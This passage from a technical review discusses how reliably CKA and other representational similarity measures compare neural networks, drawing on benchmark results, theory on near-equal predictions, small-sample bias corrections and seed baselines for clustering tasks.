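*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far. It applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests check whether similarity correlates with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions among ten networks that differ only in their random seeds. Three others check whether networks trained the same way score as more similar than networks trained differently, with five networks in each group. Depending on the test, the groups differ in the share of random labels in their training data, in how reliably an artificial clue predicts the label, or in how much the training inputs were altered. The sixth test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get farther apart.

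The table shows their results for one network and dataset of each type. The Jaccard measure is the average overlap between an input's nearest neighbours in the two representations. The middle three tests have a maximum of 1. Their chance level is the share of pairs that belong to the same group, which would be 0.17 with five groups of five. The other tests are rank correlations, with signs set so that higher is better.

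| Test | CKA, graphs | CKA, text | CKA, images | Jaccard, graphs | Jaccard, text | Jaccard, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
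| Distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

No measure was best for text, images and graphs alike. Overall, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while the Jaccard measure ranked first for images. RSA didn't stand out in any of the three.

The test with random labels resembles a comparison of tasks because the groups share inputs but differ in labels. CKA separated the groups perfectly for images but only partly for text. On the same text networks, a measure that rotates one representation onto the other and then compares directions scored 0.99. Small choices within a measure also mattered. Two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale the representations scored 0.49 and 0.86 on this test.

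The group tests assume that networks trained differently also represent inputs differently, which may not be true. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks behaved as intended, but networks that behave alike can still work differently internally.

### Nearly equal predictions from different representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies how far a model's predictions determine its representations. The theory covers models that compute label probabilities by applying a softmax to the scores $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation of the input $x$ and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label $y$. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other, provided that the vectors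 span the whole space.

This conclusion does not hold when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that, for any small $\epsilon$, two models can have an average KL divergence below $\epsilon$ and still have representations that are far from being linear transformations of each other.

A simplified version of their construction has four labels. One network arranges its label vectors around a circle in the order cat, dog, ship, truck, and another uses the order cat, dog, truck, ship. Both represent each picture as a vector of length 1 in the direction of its correct label, so both classify every picture correctly. They differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong labels, because ship is opposite cat in the first network and truck is opposite cat in the second. With label vectors of length 3, the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.13. With length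 10, the wrong labels get almost no probability and the divergence falls to 0.0005. CKA between the networks is 0.50 in both cases, because changing the length of the label vectors doesn't change the picture vectors.

In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. They also found classes arranged differently in real networks. In one CIFAR-10 network with a two-dimensional representation, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, but in a retrained copy they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55.

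These networks are weaker evidence than the theorem because their predictions weren't close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

To guarantee similar representations, a distance between predictions has to take very small probabilities into account. In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved such a guarantee for the difference in logits, the scores before the softmax. KL divergence limits this difference only if no probability falls below some $\tau$:

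$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.001, the bound multiplies the KL divergence by about 190,000, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a squared logit difference of up to 191. The guarantee is therefore useless in most practical cases.

This theory applies only when there are more labels than dimensions, so it doesn't cover SeisTask, which has two labels and 192 dimensions. SeisTask's predictions amount to one number per recording, so matching them should determine its representations even less.

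CKA can also be low for networks with exactly the same outputs, because it is not invariant to every invertible linear map. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicated units alone can push it towards zero. If two networks compute the same two uncorrelated features, but one has 20 copies of the first and one of the second while the other has the reverse, their CKA is 0.10. Yet both contain the same features, and later layers could easily compensate for the different numbers of copies.

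A low score is therefore poor evidence that two tasks need different models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that networks often behaved similarly despite low representational similarity. Very high similarity did predict similar behaviour, but that result is for a measure other than CKA. The experiments with deleted components show that accuracy can fall a long way while CKA stays high.

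### Few inputs and many features

CKA also has a statistical bias. If there are few inputs and many features, unrelated representations can get a high score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of random numbers with $N$ rows and $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns, which can be written as

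$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1 + N + 1} \cdot \frac{P_2}{P_2 + N + 1}}.$$

With 1,000 features in each network, this gives 0.91 for unrelated representations when there are 100 inputs and 0.09 when there are 10,000.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, which hold each input's inner product with itself. These entries are always positive, and with many random features they are far larger than the others, so any two such matrices look alike. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and corrects the centring. Its average is about zero for unrelated data, and individual scores can be negative.

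Murphy and colleagues showed the effect by comparing image networks with human brain recordings. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for one type of scan and not at all for another. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data. With the correct order, it was slightly positive for the first type of scan and about zero for the second, so the apparent similarity for the second type did not depend on the pictures.

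SeisTask compares 192 features on 840 recordings, for which the formula gives a bias of 0.19. The true bias is probably smaller, because features in a trained network are correlated and behave like fewer independent ones. The bias would affect clustering mainly if it differed between pairs. This could happen because networks trained on some tasks may use more independent features than others, and pairs of those networks would then look more similar than they are.

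Debiasing adds almost no computation. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used the debiased estimator with 25,000 inputs, and its shuffled control stayed below 0.0006. For measures without a debiased formula, one can shuffle the inputs many times and use the resulting scores to adjust the original. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that scores adjusted this way closely match debiased CKA. But neither correction removes random error. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) needed about 10,000 ImageNet images before linear CKA between its networks stabilized.

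### Telling seeds from tasks

The seed baseline suggested for SeisTask compares the similarity between networks trained on different tasks with the similarity between networks trained on the same task from different seeds. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) measured both. Park trained small language models on seven geometric tasks about the same 5,075 cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, with three seeds per task. CKA varied substantially between seeds of the same task, but differences between tasks were still clear, and the distance task was especially unlike the rest.

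Failed training can look like distribution shift when tasks are clustered by CKA. On one task in the matrix, the models failed to learn whether two line segments cross, and their CKA with the other models was close to zero. Clustering would have isolated this task as extremely shifted. Models could learn the same task when they trained on any other task alongside it.

The seed baseline can change which tasks look closest. The table shows two invented pairs, with scores from 0 to 100.

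| Pair | Same task, different seeds (average) | Different tasks | 100 minus similarity | Shortfall from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| C and D | 95 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

The uncorrected distance between A and B is larger than the distance between C and D. But two networks trained on the same task already differ by most of the distance between A and B, so the change of task matters much more for C and D.

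A permutation test can show whether such a shortfall could be due to chance. The test pools the networks from both tasks, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the shortfall. Three networks per task allow only ten divisions, so the p-value can't go below 0.1. Four per task allow 35 divisions, making four the smallest number of networks per task that can reach the usual 5% level. SeisTask's ten per task allow 92,378.

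The baseline networks should differ in everything that varies by accident between tasks. If each task's networks all train on the same 100 recordings, they may share quirks of that sample, which would make the baseline too high. If all tasks start from one pretrained model, the baseline networks should too. The spread among the fine-tuned BERT networks also shows that seed differences aren't pure noise.

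*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) measured the similarity between MAML networks from different seeds, before and after they adapted to a task. Adaptation hardly changed the similarity, whether measured by canonical correlation or CKA. This supports the idea that MAML mostly reuses the features it learned in meta-training.

### Where CKA works well

CKA is popular partly because it takes little compute. For one pair of networks in SeisTask, the main matrix product takes about 31 million multiplications, which run in a fraction of a second. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes CKA in small batches, so the activations don't all have to fit in memory at once, even for very large networks. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) cites evidence that CKA gives similar results to other measures and is faster to compute, but warns that it can underestimate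 the similarity of layers of different types.

CKA can also compare layers of different widths, which a unit-by-unit comparison can't do. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found sensible relationships between the layers of different architectures, where other indexes failed. They also found that CKA between networks approached 1 as they got wider, so scores from a wide architecture may differ too little to tell tasks apart.

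CKA often correlates with model behaviour in aggregate. In SeisTask, groups of task pairs with higher similarity had higher average accuracy. Park added 100 fictional cities to a model trained on all seven tasks, fine-tuned it on one task involving those cities, and tested it on the others. CKA between the single-task models partly predicted which tasks would improve, even though the fine-tuned model was not one of them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found a link between CKA and how language models behave when they interact that held for four versions of CKA and two ways of combining layers.

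These are trends over many pairs, and they were weak in other experiments. For example, the rank correlation with transfer between African languages was 0.10. CKA is therefore better for sorting many tasks into broad groups than for deciding whether two particular tasks are close.

### What to report with a clustering

A paper that clusters tasks by CKA should state which inputs the networks received, how many there were and whether every pair of networks received the same ones. It should use the debiased estimator and include a control with shuffled inputs. It should also report whether the clusters remain when the inputs with the largest activations are removed.

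The choice of layer can affect measured similarity as much as the choice of inputs. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compared models pretrained on different synthetic databases. For three pairs, CKA ranged from 0.938 to 0.944 in the early layers and from 0.718 to 0.824 in the late ones. A tree built from the early layers would depend on differences of less than 0.01. Researchers should choose the layer before they look at the transfer results and show the tree for at least one other layer.

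For every task, readers need the number of networks, how they differed, their average similarity to one another and their accuracy on that task. The accuracy would reveal cases such as the line-crossing task, where low similarity only means that training failed.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures. The Procrustes distance and the Jaccard measure are good choices because they respond to different changes than CKA does. In the study of synthetic databases, even clustering by the closeness of models' weights and clustering by CKA gave different results. The simplest way to compare two clusterings is to count how many tasks stay on the same side of the split, but this needs a baseline too. Two unrelated splits of 243 tasks into 102 and 141 would agree on about 51% of the tasks.

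Tasks that switch groups when the measure, layer or seeds change don't have to go into either group. In a collection as large as SeisTask, an experimenter could leave out a few dozen of them and still have enough for training and testing.
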